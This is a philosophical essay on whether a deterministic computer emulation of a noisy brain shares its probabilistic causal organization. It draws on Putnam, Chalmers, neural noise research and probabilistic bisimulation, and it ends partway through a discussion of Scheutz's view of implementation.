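# When two random systems share a causal organization: noisy brains and their deterministic emulation

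## Functional organization with probabilities in it

Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, a silicon device could have a mind like a human one if its parts affected one another in the same pattern as the parts of a brain. That pattern, described without reference to what the parts are made of, is the system's causal organization. To state it exactly, functionalists usually borrow from computer science the idea of an automaton, a machine with a list of possible states and rules that determine which state comes next.

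Brains are noisy, though. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, may pass on a signal once and fail to pass on the same signal the next time, so a realistic table of rules for a brain would have to give probabilities. A digital emulation, meaning a program that reproduces the activity of a brain part by part, usually computes numbers that look random and uses them to settle each uncertain step. It therefore does exactly the same thing every time it is run from the same starting point. It is unclear whether such a program has the causal organization of the noisy brain or only resembles it from the outside. Philosophers have published very little on this question, but they have defined causal organization carefully, and one can work out what their definitions imply.

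### Putnam's machine table

Functionalism included probabilities from early on. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He argued against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For that theory to be true, a single kind of physical-chemical state must occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and it must be one that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought this condition would be hard to meet.

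His alternative uses what he called a Probabilistic Automaton, which resembles a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized step-by-step computer, except that its transitions between states can have any probability. For each combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs, its Machine Table gives the probabilities of the next states and of the motor outputs. An ordinary Turing machine is the special case in which every transition probability is 0 or 1.

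A Description, in Putnam's sense, is a true claim that some system has states whose comings and goings fit a particular table. The table is then the system's Functional Organization relative to that Description, and the state it occupies at a given moment is its Total State. The table does not give the physical nature of these states. It picks them out only by how likely they are to lead to one another and to the various outputs. (Putnam makes an exception for the sense organs and motor organs, for which he assumes a physical specification.)

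The hypothesis about pain has four clauses. First, all organisms that can feel pain are Probabilistic Automata. Second, each has at least one Description of the right kind. Third, none divides into parts that each have such a Description, which is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism that can feel pain. Fourth, each such Description has a set of sensory inputs, and an organism with that Description is in pain exactly when it receives some of them. Putnam admits that the first clause is empty, because everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description. The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on what "of the right kind" means, which he only sketches. The table should include something like a preference ordering, something like learning from experience, and sensors that normally signal bodily damage.

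Since organization is relative to a Description, a brain and an emulation could share one table and differ on a more detailed one. Putnam also allows the transition probabilities themselves to differ. He expects those of different species that get hungry or thirsty to be more or less similar, "within wide and ill defined limits". That tolerance makes sense for thirst, which a person shares with a dog, but it is less clear that it would be strict enough for an emulation meant to reproduce one particular person's mind.

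### Chalmers's combinatorial state automaton

A table is abstract, so a functionalist also has to say when it describes the workings of a physical brain. Philosophers call this relation implementation. The mathematical theory of computation does not cover it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. David Chalmers gave a widely cited account of it in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993.

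Chalmers begins with the finite-state automaton, which is in one unstructured state at a time, and finds it too coarse because it leaves out the system's parts. The total state of his combinatorial state automaton, or CSA, is a list of component states. The components might represent the squares of a Turing machine's tape or the neurons of a brain. Each component can take finitely many values, and in the simple case there are finitely many components. Each component has its own rule, a function that gives its next value from the entire previous list and the input.

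To implement a CSA, a physical system must divide into components that correspond to those of the automaton, with a mapping from each component's physical states to the formal values of its counterpart. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, stipulates that each component occupies its own physical region. For every rule of the automaton, if the system is in a physical state that maps to the rule's starting list and receives an input that maps to the rule's input, this must reliably cause the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to the ones the rule prescribes.

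The word "reliably" blocks an argument that Putnam, by then a critic of computational functionalism, made in 1988. The exact physical state of a rock never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so one can label its states in the odd minutes A and its states in the even minutes B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, just like an automaton that alternates between two states, and the same method works for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers replies that the rock has matched only a single run. Had its surroundings been slightly different, A might have led somewhere else. The automaton's table may also contain rules that this run never used, such as one that takes C to D. A real implementation must satisfy the conditional that if it were in C, it would go to D, even if it is never in C. A CSA with 1,000 components of ten values each has at least 10^1000 such conditionals, and very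 few physical systems will satisfy them all.

Requiring strong conditionals does not by itself stop the simpler automata from being implemented trivially. Chalmers shows that any object containing a clock and a dial satisfies these conditionals for every finite-state automaton without inputs. A weaker version of the result holds for automata with inputs if the object also has a memory for its inputs. He therefore moves to combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), whose parts have to vary independently.

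Some philosophers doubt that states which never occur can matter so much. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) is a rejoinder to Chalmers on this point, and Chalmers himself reports a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently inactive. This makes some conditional about that part false, but it is hard to believe that it changes the subject's experience. Probabilities sharpen the dispute, because a 10 percent chance of an event is a fact about the system even when the event doesn't happen. Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on actual events will say that it depends on the sequence of states that occurs, whatever the probabilities behind it.

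Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects instead that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, which makes it too powerful to be a computational model in the usual sense. Brown also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers wanted to exclude. A probabilistic CSA would have both problems.

Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if any change that preserves a system's causal organization also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a neuron with a silicon chip that has the same inputs and outputs. He argues that most mental properties are organizational invariants, unlike flying or digestion. He characterizes belief, learning and perception by their causal roles. For conscious experience, he imagines a switch between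 a neural circuit and an equivalent silicon one, and argues that if flipping it changed the experience, the subject would be unable to notice. He excepts properties that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge. In a note added in 2011, he says that the link between organization and mind holds by natural law, so the same organization without consciousness remains metaphysically possible. Since a CSA description specifies a system's parts, their states and their pattern of interaction, any system that implements the right CSA should have the same mental properties, except those that depend partly on the environment.

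### Writing probabilities into the rules

Chalmers devotes one sentence to probabilistic automata, saying that they need only "simple changes in the definition" of a CSA and in the corresponding account of implementation. The paper does not make the changes, and the 1996 paper on rocks has no probabilistic case either. Frances Egan, commenting on Chalmers, speaks of "minor tweaking". In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) defends a rival view, on which a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it. He too treats only deterministic models, and calls the extension to stochastic ones "straightforward". Retellings of Putnam's own proposal also tend to omit its probabilities. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, presents it as the Turing-machine version of functionalism.

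They may well be right that the change is easy to write down. The smallest possible case is a unit, here called the noisy bit, with two states, 0 and 1. At each step it keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1.

| Present state | Probability that 0 comes next | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under Chalmers's condition as it stands, the noisy bit does not implement any deterministic automaton that has 0 and 1 as its states, because being in state 0 does not reliably cause either value to follow. In the 1996 paper Chalmers allows that the right transition might have to follow "in all (or perhaps most) situations", but the looser reading makes the problem worse. The noisy bit keeps its value nine times out of ten, so on that reading it implements an automaton that never changes state. A unit that flips once in a thousand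 steps would implement the same automaton, so the condition would not distinguish the two units.

So the fixed rule has to go, and a table of transition probabilities has to take its place. Neither Putnam nor Chalmers wrote the following definition, but it is the obvious way to combine them. Divide the system into components and map their physical states to formal values as before. Then, for every total state S, every input I and every possible next total state S′, require that

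P(next physical state maps to S′, given that the present one maps to S and the input maps to I) = p(S′ | S, I),

where p(S′ | S, I) is the entry in the automaton's table. Outputs get the same treatment. If every entry is 0 or 1, this comes back to something very close to Chalmers's condition.

The table has to cover the total state, because separate tables for the parts can miss correlations between them. Suppose two noisy bits each flip with probability 0.1 at every step. If they flip independently, both flip in the same step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a single shared disturbance flips them, both flip with probability 0.1. Each bit taken alone has the same table in both cases. In an ordinary CSA, the rules for the components determine the rule for the whole, but with probabilities they do so only if the noise in each part is independent of the noise in the others.

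The requirement about states that do not occur also applies to random systems. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through on one run. Starting from 0, the noisy bit produces the trajectory 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.073. Over a long trajectory, about a tenth of the steps will be flips. A recording of that trajectory contains the same flips, but it does not have a 10 percent chance of doing something different at each step. Chalmers makes a similar point about a videotape of his life, which could go through the same states as he did without being a cognitive system. The probabilities in the definition must therefore describe what the system would be likely to do from each state, and the frequencies on one run are only evidence of those probabilities.

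This definition does not settle whether the probabilities must hold for each detailed physical state or only on average across the detailed states that map to the same formal state. The difference matters a great deal for emulations. Chalmers's original condition requires the right successor to follow from every detailed state. If the probabilistic version also applies to each one, every detailed state that counts as a 0 must itself have a 0.9 chance of staying a 0. If it applies only to the group, the chance need only average 0.9, so some detailed states may be certain to stay a 0 while others are certain to flip.

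Computers usually produce noise in the second way. A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic procedure that expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A program can emulate the noisy bit by taking a number between 0 and 1 from the generator at each step and flipping the bit whenever the number is below 0.1. Over many steps the bit flips about a tenth of the time, but anyone who knows the procedure and the seed can predict every flip. Each detailed state of the machine, including the generator's memory, has exactly one successor.

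The emulated bit is still more than a recording, because if someone set it to 1 halfway through a run, it would continue from 1, although it would flip at the same steps as before. Does a program like this share the noisy bit's causal organization, or does it have that of a larger deterministic machine that only behaves like the noisy bit? And is noise part of a brain's causal organization, or could an emulation leave it out and still have the same mind? Chalmers's remarks on background noise might suggest that it could.

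## Where randomness enters a brain and how far it spreads

The noisy bit flips a tenth of the time because its table lists a flip probability of 0.1. In a brain, probabilities like this come mostly from proteins and small packets of chemicals that heat keeps in constant motion. At many points only a few of these are involved, so their movements don't average out. Physiologists also use "noise" for other kinds of variation, some of which don't involve chance, and an emulation has to handle each kind differently.

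### Channels, vesicles and receptors

When the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The current that produces the spike flows through ion channels, which are proteins with a pore. A channel jumps between several distinct shapes, some open and some closed. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that thermal agitation drives these jumps, each of which takes less than a microsecond. A single voltage-gated channel is therefore quite like the noisy bit, except that it can have more than two states and the probability of a jump depends on the voltage.

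One channel's jump matters less when many other channels are nearby. If N independent channels each have probability p of being open, the fraction that is open has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points with 100 channels and 0.05 with a million. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre wide, therefore behaves almost deterministically. Palmer and O’Shea (2015), in *Solving difficult problems creatively*, give about 1 micrometre as the axon width above which channel noise no longer significantly corrupts spike trains.

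Many axons are thinner than that. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, most local connections between neurons run through branches about 0.3 micrometres wide. In simulations of axons below this width, a single sodium channel opening by chance can set off a spike that no input caused. These spikes become exponentially more frequent as the axon narrows. They would make an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres useless for signalling, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that wide.

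At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse and opens calcium channels. The calcium that enters may cause a vesicle, a small packet of transmitter chemical, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter then drifts across and opens channels on the receiving cell. Often, though, no vesicle empties. Verveen (1974), in *Random processes in the nervous system*, put release at about once in every two or three spikes. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite a release rate of about 50 percent for synapses between large cortical neurons of one type in tissue slices. For the same synapses in a living animal, the estimate is only about 10 percent.

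The difference between those two figures has a large effect. Suppose one neuron contacts another through five synapses that release independently. With a release probability of 0.5, all five fail on about 3 percent of spikes, and the second neuron receives nothing. With a probability of 0.1, this happens on about 59 percent of spikes. The Scientist's *A New Model of Synapse Strength* describes evidence from the mouse neocortex that one synapse can release several vesicles after a single spike, rather than at most one, as most researchers had assumed. Vesicles also occasionally empty without a spike.

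The effect of a successful release varies. A vesicle holds roughly 2,000 transmitter molecules, but the number differs between vesicles. The molecules start from different places in the synapse and diffuse randomly, and the receptors they reach are noisy channels. At many synapses the standard deviation of the response is more than a fifth of its mean.

Models of single neurons suggest that noise at synapses matters more than channel noise. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* compares sources of noise in a detailed model of a hippocampal cell. Random vesicle release spread spike times by 2.5 milliseconds on average and by up to 7 milliseconds. Variation in the effect of each vesicle contributed between 0.03 and 0.6 milliseconds, and channel noise between 0.02 and 0.15. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* also ranks synaptic noise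 above channel noise in a cortical neuron. Channel noise can have a larger effect further down the axon. In simulations of an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, channel noise alone spread spike arrival times by milliseconds.

### Three meanings of "noise"

A neuron usually responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Vesicle release may cause some of this variation. Release is random at the chosen level of description, meaning that the description gives its probability but no further fact that would determine whether it happens. A finer description that tracked every calcium ion in the terminal might include such a fact.

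Some of the difference may instead come from unmeasured input. The neuron receives signals from thousands of other cells, and these signals change with the animal's attention, movements and recent actions. Their effects look random because the physiologist has not recorded the signals, but the signals may carry information, and the neuron may respond to them in a perfectly regular way.

Chaos can then turn a small difference into a large one. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states diverge rapidly even if the rules are deterministic. If a difference doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would grow about a thousandfold in 100 milliseconds and a billionfold in 300. Chaos needs an initial difference to amplify, but a change in the positions of a few molecules could be enough.

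In an automaton's table, random vesicle release puts probabilities between 0 and 1 into the rules, while unmeasured input should appear as input. Suppose a unit flips exactly when a neighbouring cell signals to it, and the neighbour signals at random on a tenth of the steps. Someone who could not see the neighbour would describe the unit as a noisy bit, but once the table includes the neighbour's signal, all of the unit's entries are 0 or 1. Chaos adds no entries, because it results from the rules already in the table.

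Experiments that control the input suggest that a good deal of apparent noise is unmeasured input. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, recorded from neurons in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs and injected current directly into the cell to test spike generation separately from synaptic transmission. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, a cell fired nearly the same number of spikes on each repeat, but small irregularities in the intervals between spikes added up. The standard deviation of spike time across repeats grew from about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to about 31 milliseconds for the last.

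They then added random fluctuations, generated on a computer and filtered to resemble the combined effect of many synapses, and injected exactly the same waveform repeatedly. The spikes now occurred at nearly the same times in each repetition. All ten cells could produce nearly 100 percent of their spikes in clusters with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond. The precision fell when the current fluctuated more slowly. A single spike train might have looked like noise, although it followed a current that the experimenters could repeat. The step from current to spike is thus close to deterministic when the current changes quickly. The experiment does not show how reliable the synapses are, and Mainen and Sejnowski acknowledge that unreliable synapses could degrade the timing.

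Neurons in live animals can be precise too. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came within brief windows, lasting milliseconds, after a touch began. Physiologists often compare spike counts with a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at random and the variance of the count equals its mean. The responses to touch varied less than this, and often as little as is mathematically possible. (Some variance is unavoidable, because a cell cannot fire half a spike. A cell that averages half a spike per touch must have a variance of at least 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a Poisson process.)

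How variably a neuron responds also depends on the stimulus, so assigning it a single noise level is misleading. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that the same cells in the primary visual cortex responded variably to moving gratings but with precise timing to natural scenes that moved as they would during eye movements.

A simple deterministic mechanism can turn modest noise in a neuron into highly variable output. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, found that the membrane voltage of visual neurons varied rather little between repeats, while their firing rates varied a lot. The firing threshold explains the difference, because a small change in voltage has a large effect on firing when the cell is close to the threshold.

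### What happens after one extra spike

*Neural variability, or lack thereof* argues that synaptic failures mostly cancel out, because they are largely independent and each neuron adds up the effects of many synapses. For example, if 1,000 spikes arrive at synapses with a release probability of 0.1, about 100 will release a vesicle, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The total is uncertain by only about a tenth, even though the outcome at any one synapse is very uncertain. But a tenth may still be enough to add or remove a spike, and the effect of that change depends on how the rest of the network responds.

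In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. They recorded from individual cells in the living rat's barrel cortex, the area that processes whisker touch. If a neuron had 1,400 targets, it would only have to raise each one's chance of firing by 2 percentage points to produce that many extra spikes. In separate recordings, a single spike produced a detectable rise in the firing rate of the local network.

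From this sensitivity, London and colleagues calculated that a neuron's voltage must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They call this variation pure noise and conclude that the cortex probably relies more on firing rates than on exact spike times. The calculation is theoretical, and it doesn't imply that each of the 28 spikes causes another 28 without limit. Many cortical cells are inhibitory, meaning they make their targets less likely to fire. In the upper layers of mouse cortex, one spike from an excitatory neuron can trigger spikes in nearby inhibitory cells but not in nearby excitatory ones, so its net effect is to inhibit the local network.

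Nolte and colleagues could follow the consequences further because they used a simulation. Their model of a small block of rat cortex has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Random numbers determine which synapses release a vesicle, when synapses release one without a spike, and how certain ion channels open and close in 1,137 irregularly firing inhibitory neurons. Every neuron also receives a weakly noisy current. The researchers saved 40 complete states of the model and resumed it twice from each, using different random seeds. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two resumed runs were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. A slight resemblance persisted for around 400 milliseconds.

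To test whether the two copies had separated only because they kept receiving different random numbers, the researchers gave both the same numbers and added one spike to one neuron in one copy. The copies still diverged, though more slowly, and their voltages ended up differing by a similarly large amount. Even a tiny pulse of current, which moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually had a similar effect.

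In this test, each spike that arrives at a simulated synapse uses the next random number in a sequence. An extra spike gives every later spike at that synapse a different number, so the perturbation changes the noise as well as the activity. (The emulated noisy bit avoids this problem because it draws one number at every step, whatever its state.) Nolte and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a version of the synapse that uses no random numbers, and found a similar divergence.

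They also did the reverse, keeping the noise and removing the network's response to it. They recorded the spikes from one run and replayed them to every neuron with fresh random numbers at the synapses, so that a change in one neuron could not affect another. Each neuron still added up all its inputs, as the averaging argument requires, but its voltage quickly diverged between replays. The differences stayed smaller than in the connected network. When they replayed the spikes without noise and added one extra spike, the disturbance was small and soon died away. In this model, averaging leaves enough synaptic noise to disturb individual neurons, and the network makes the disturbance much larger.

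Synaptic noise was the most important source. The copies separated about as fast with only release failures switched on as with every source on, but much more slowly with only channel noise. The speed of divergence stayed roughly the same when the researchers changed the balance of excitation and inhibition, and when they surrounded the block with six others to make a network of about 220,000 neurons.

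The copies stayed similar in some respects. For most neurons, the number of spikes varied less between runs than it would in a Poisson process. When the copies also received recorded signals from the thalamus, which passes touch information to the cortex, activity across the population looked almost identical from run to run. A small group of neurons fired at nearly the same times in each run, although voltages still diverged about as quickly as before. These results put an upper limit on reliability, because the signals from the thalamus were identical in every run, which they would not be in an animal.

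If real cortex behaves like this model, an emulation that began with a perfect copy of a brain's state could not follow that brain's exact trajectory for long without also being given the outcome of every vesicle release. A biological copy of the brain would have the same problem, so it would be unreasonable to demand a matching trajectory from the emulation. The emulation and the brain could still share the probability of each trajectory, along with coarser features such as the response to a touch.

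### Variability and determinism

None of these observations shows that the laws of physics are indeterministic. Repeated trials could show that only if an experimenter restored every molecule in the brain to exactly the same state and then saw a different result. Nobody can restore a brain that precisely, so real trials always start from slightly different states, and chaotic amplification can turn those differences into different spikes even if each molecule obeys deterministic laws. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, for example, activity varies from seed to seed, but the saved state and the seed determine everything in a given run.

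A simple system can produce output that looks random. Verveen describes an electronic device that receives five regular series of pulses, each at a different frequency, and emits a pulse whenever two or more arrive close together. Its output is very hard to distinguish from a random series. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* notes that deterministic chaos can also look random without any explicit source of noise.

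Palmer and O'Shea think the randomness in neurons is more fundamental than this. In an essay they present as partly speculative, they trace thermal noise in ion channels to quantum decoherence, in which a quantum system's properties become definite, apparently at random, as it interacts with its surroundings. They suggest that this noise contributes to creative thinking and that, if it is essential, a deterministic computer with a limited energy supply could not fully emulate a brain. They doubt that chaos, an alternative source of the randomness, could explain why thin axons are noisier than thick ones, but they acknowledge that the question is still open.

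That last argument is weak. Thick axons are more reliable than thin ones because they contain many channels whose fluctuations average out. This averaging requires only that the channels be roughly independent, so it works the same way whether each channel jumps by pure chance or because of collisions that follow fixed laws. We would therefore expect the difference in reliability on either view.

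For some purposes it may not matter which view is right. Verveen calls a process random within a system if the system cannot predict or influence its effects in detail, even if an outsider could predict them completely. By that standard, the numbers from a pseudo-random generator could be random for an emulated brain that had no access to the generator.

### Noise that neurons share

Neurons also vary together, so their noise is not entirely private. To measure this, physiologists present the same stimulus many times and subtract each neuron's average response from its response on each trial. They then correlate the remaining variations in pairs of neurons. This noise correlation is 0 when the two neurons' variations have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

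Correlations between the spike counts of cortical neurons are typically small and positive. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, found an average of about 0.12 between neighbouring neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the monkey's visual cortex. Other studies have often found values between 0.1 and 0.2, but Ecker and colleagues (2010), in *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits*, reported only about 0.01 in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys. The brain area, the animal's state and the time over which researchers count spikes probably all affect the result.

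Even a small correlation between neurons limits how much averaging their activity reduces noise. If n neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For 100 neurons with independent noise, the standard deviation of the average is 10 percent of a single neuron's. With r = 0.01 it is 14 percent, and with r = 0.12 it is 36 percent. In the last case, adding more neurons barely reduces the figure, which cannot fall below √0.12, or about 35 percent.

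Vesicle releases at different synapses are largely independent, so they cannot produce these correlations by themselves. Two neurons vary together because they receive signals from some of the same cells, belong to the same loops of connections, or are both affected by a change in alertness. Much of this shared influence is part of the brain's causal organization. An emulation that included every synapse and all the relevant inputs could use independent random numbers for each release, and the correlations would arise from the connections. A coarser emulation might omit some connections and replace their effects with a separate stream of random numbers for each neuron. It could then match each neuron's individual variability and still get the probabilities for the whole brain wrong, as with the two noisy bits that share a disturbance.

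## Criteria for matching two probabilistic automata

A brain and its emulation have different states. The brain's detailed states include the positions of molecules, while the emulation's include the contents of a pseudo-random generator. Deciding whether the two share a causal organization therefore requires a rule for comparing probabilistic automata with different states. Mathematicians and computer scientists have devised several such rules for their own purposes, and the rules differ in how much detail they leave out.

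Before applying any of the criteria, one labels each state with whatever about it has to match directly. The labels might cover only outputs, such as the movements of an arm. A functionalist who thinks that individual neurons matter would include the formal value of every neuron, which makes every criterion stricter.

### Possible trajectories and their probabilities

The weakest rule counts two automata as matching if both could produce at least one sequence of labels in common. This is close to the standard that Putnam's rock met. Chalmers objected that an automaton contains many possibilities that do not show up in a single run.

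Requiring instead that every sequence possible for one automaton be possible for the other is still far too weak for noisy systems, because it ignores how probable the sequences are. The noisy bit, which flips with probability 0.1, would match a unit that flips with probability 0.5, because if both start at 0, each can produce every sequence that begins with 0. A short run may not clearly favour either. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a probability of about 0.073 for the noisy bit and about 0.063 for the other unit. Over 100 steps, however, the noisy bit is about 10^16 times more likely to produce any particular sequence with ten flips.

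A much better rule requires equal distributions over observable sequences. Two automata A and B match if, for every finite sequence of labels x0, x1, ..., xn,

P_A(x0, x1, ..., xn) = P_B(x0, x1, ..., xn).

If the automata take inputs, the equation has to hold for every sequence of inputs. An experimenter could check this, at least approximately, by starting both systems many times and counting how often each resulting sequence occurs.

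How much such a match establishes depends on the labels. If they cover only outputs, the match is a probabilistic counterpart of what Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, calls weak equivalence. Two computers are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if they also get from input to output by the same method. Sprevak thinks cognitive science needs strong equivalence because its disputes are often about internal structure, and he endorses Putnam's remark that a theory of implementation based only on inputs and outputs would turn cognitive science into a form of behaviourism. Richer labels capture more of the internal structure, but two states with the same label can still lead to different futures, and comparing label sequences can miss this.

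### Exact lumping and probabilistic bisimulation

Stricter rules compare what would happen from each state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied the simplest case, a Markov chain, which is a probabilistic automaton without inputs. Lumping a chain means sorting its states into groups and treating each group as one state. Lumping is exact when, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving to the second. The groups then form a smaller Markov chain whose transition probabilities are the same wherever the original chain starts.

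Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended the idea to systems with inputs in 1991, in *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing*. For states with labels, their condition comes to the following. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts states into classes so that any two states s and t in the same class have the same label and, for every input a and every class C,

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | t, a), where both sums run over all states u in C.

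One can compare two automata by putting all their states into a single list and looking for a way to sort them into classes that places the two starting states in the same class. If the automata have no inputs, this is exact lumping applied to the combined list. Neither automaton has to be a simplified version of the other.

A three-state chain illustrates the condition. States x and y are labeled "quiet", and z is labeled "active".

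| Present state | Probability of x next | Probability of y next | Probability of z next |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| z | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The classes {x, y} and {z} satisfy the condition. From either x or y, the probability of entering {z} is 0.3 and the probability of staying in {x, y} is 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2 from x, 0.1 + 0.6 from y). The chain therefore matches a two-state automaton that goes from quiet to active with probability 0.3 and from active to quiet with probability 0.6. The probability of going to x next is 0.5 from x and only 0.1 from y, but this difference doesn't matter because those moves remain inside one class.

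Now raise the probability of going from y to z to 0.4, and lower the probability of staying at y to 0.5. The probabilities of becoming active are 0.3 from x and 0.4 from y, so the condition fails. A two-state table has only one entry for "quiet to active", and no number is right for it. When the chain has just become quiet, it is in x two thirds of the time, and its chance of becoming active next is about 0.333. If it stays quiet for another step, the chance rises to 0.345, and after one more to about 0.351. The grouped system has acquired a memory of how long it has been quiet. (For certain starting distributions a grouped chain can have fixed probabilities even though exact lumping fails, a looser condition called weak lumpability that matters for emulations.)

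For a finite automaton, the following procedure finds the coarsest sorting that works. It first groups all states with the same label. If two states in a group have different probabilities of moving into some group, it puts them in separate groups, and it repeats this step until no group needs splitting. In the altered chain, the first pass separates x from y and leaves nothing else to split.

If one chain lumps exactly into a second, and the second into a third, then the first lumps exactly into the third. Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that implementation should work the same way, so that a physical system that implements one computation also implements any computation which that computation implements. He calls this the simulation principle. An emulated brain usually runs on several layers of software, so an account of implementation that violated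 the principle would give odd results.

### An early choice and a late choice

Two machines each run for two steps and end in state b or state c. In the early machine, a fair random choice at step one leads to one of two middle states, M1 or M2, which have the same label. At step two, M1 always leads to b and M2 always leads to c. The late machine always goes to a single middle state, M, at step one. M has the same label as M1 and M2, and the fair random choice between b and c occurs at step two.

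Both machines produce the sequences "start, middle, b" and "start, middle, c" with probability 0.5 each, so no number of runs from the start will tell them apart. But M1 leads to b with probability 1, M2 with probability 0, and M with probability 0.5, so bisimulation places these states in separate classes. The starting states must then be in different classes too, because only one of them leads to the class of M.

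To detect the difference, an experimenter would have to stop a machine halfway, copy its middle state and run the copy repeatedly. Ten runs from the early machine's middle state will all end in the same letter, while ten runs from M's middle state will do so in only about one of every 500 sets of ten. Nolte and colleagues did something similar with simulated cortex, saving a state and resuming it with different random seeds. Nobody can do this with a living brain, and with an emulation the result depends on whether the copied state includes the generator's memory.

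When Larsen and Skou defined probabilistic bisimilarity, they also showed that tests can distinguish processes that are not bisimilar. According to Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, van Breugel and colleagues used advanced tools from topology to show that bisimilarity coincides with a simple kind of testing equivalence even when the states form a continuum. Deng and Feng give an elementary proof for finite systems. Experiments can therefore, in principle, distinguish systems that are not bisimilar, although they may require access that no one has to a brain.

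*Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Panangaden, 2016) presents a simple modal logic that characterizes when two states of a probabilistic system behave equivalently. Larsen and Skou had proved a similar theorem, but only for discrete systems with a limit on how many ways a state could branch. A formula in such a logic can put one probability inside another, for example "with probability at least 0.5, the next state is one that leads to b with certainty". This formula is true of the early machine's starting state and false of the late machine's. The probability of ending in b does not, by itself, distinguish the two machines.

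The two machines also bear on whether a probabilistic CSA must have the right probabilities from every detailed state or only on average. If we treat M1 and M2 as a single formal state with a 0.5 chance of leading to b, the early machine has the right probability only on average, because an experimenter who put it into M1 would always get b. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's strict conditionals for deterministic machines therefore has good reason to want bisimulation for probabilistic ones.

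An alternative criterion would count the two machines as equivalent. *Probabilistic Bisimulation: Naturally on Distributions* defines bisimulation for systems viewed as transforming a whole probability distribution over states at each step. After step one, the early machine's distribution is half M1 and half M2, while the late machine's is entirely M. Both give probability 1 to the label "middle", and both become half b and half c at the next step. These two distributions match if a match requires only that they agree on labels now and continue to agree later.

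That comparison is a strange one for a functionalist, though it may be right for an engineer who cares about many identical devices. A particular early machine is in either M1 or M2, and what it does next depends on which. The half-and-half distribution describes a collection of such machines, or an observer's uncertainty about one of them. Mental states are supposed to belong to individual systems, so their causal roles should depend on the states those systems are actually in.

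### Scheutz's case for bisimulation

Bisimulation also appears in the philosophical debate about implementation. Chalmers describes implementation as an isomorphism between the formal structure of a computation and the causal structure of a physical system, meaning a one-to-one correspondence that preserves every transition. He first groups physical states into types, which then correspond one-to-one to the formal states.

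Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, claims that accounts based on such a correspondence are untenable. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), he had already proposed replacing "computation" and "implementation" with the idea of realizing a function, which he developed out of physical theories. In the 2001 paper he keeps implementation but bases it on bisimulation, to block unwanted implementations and fit the intuitions of people who work with computers. In an ordinary bisimulation, which involves no probabilities, two states match if every step from either one has a counterpart from the other that leads to a matched state.

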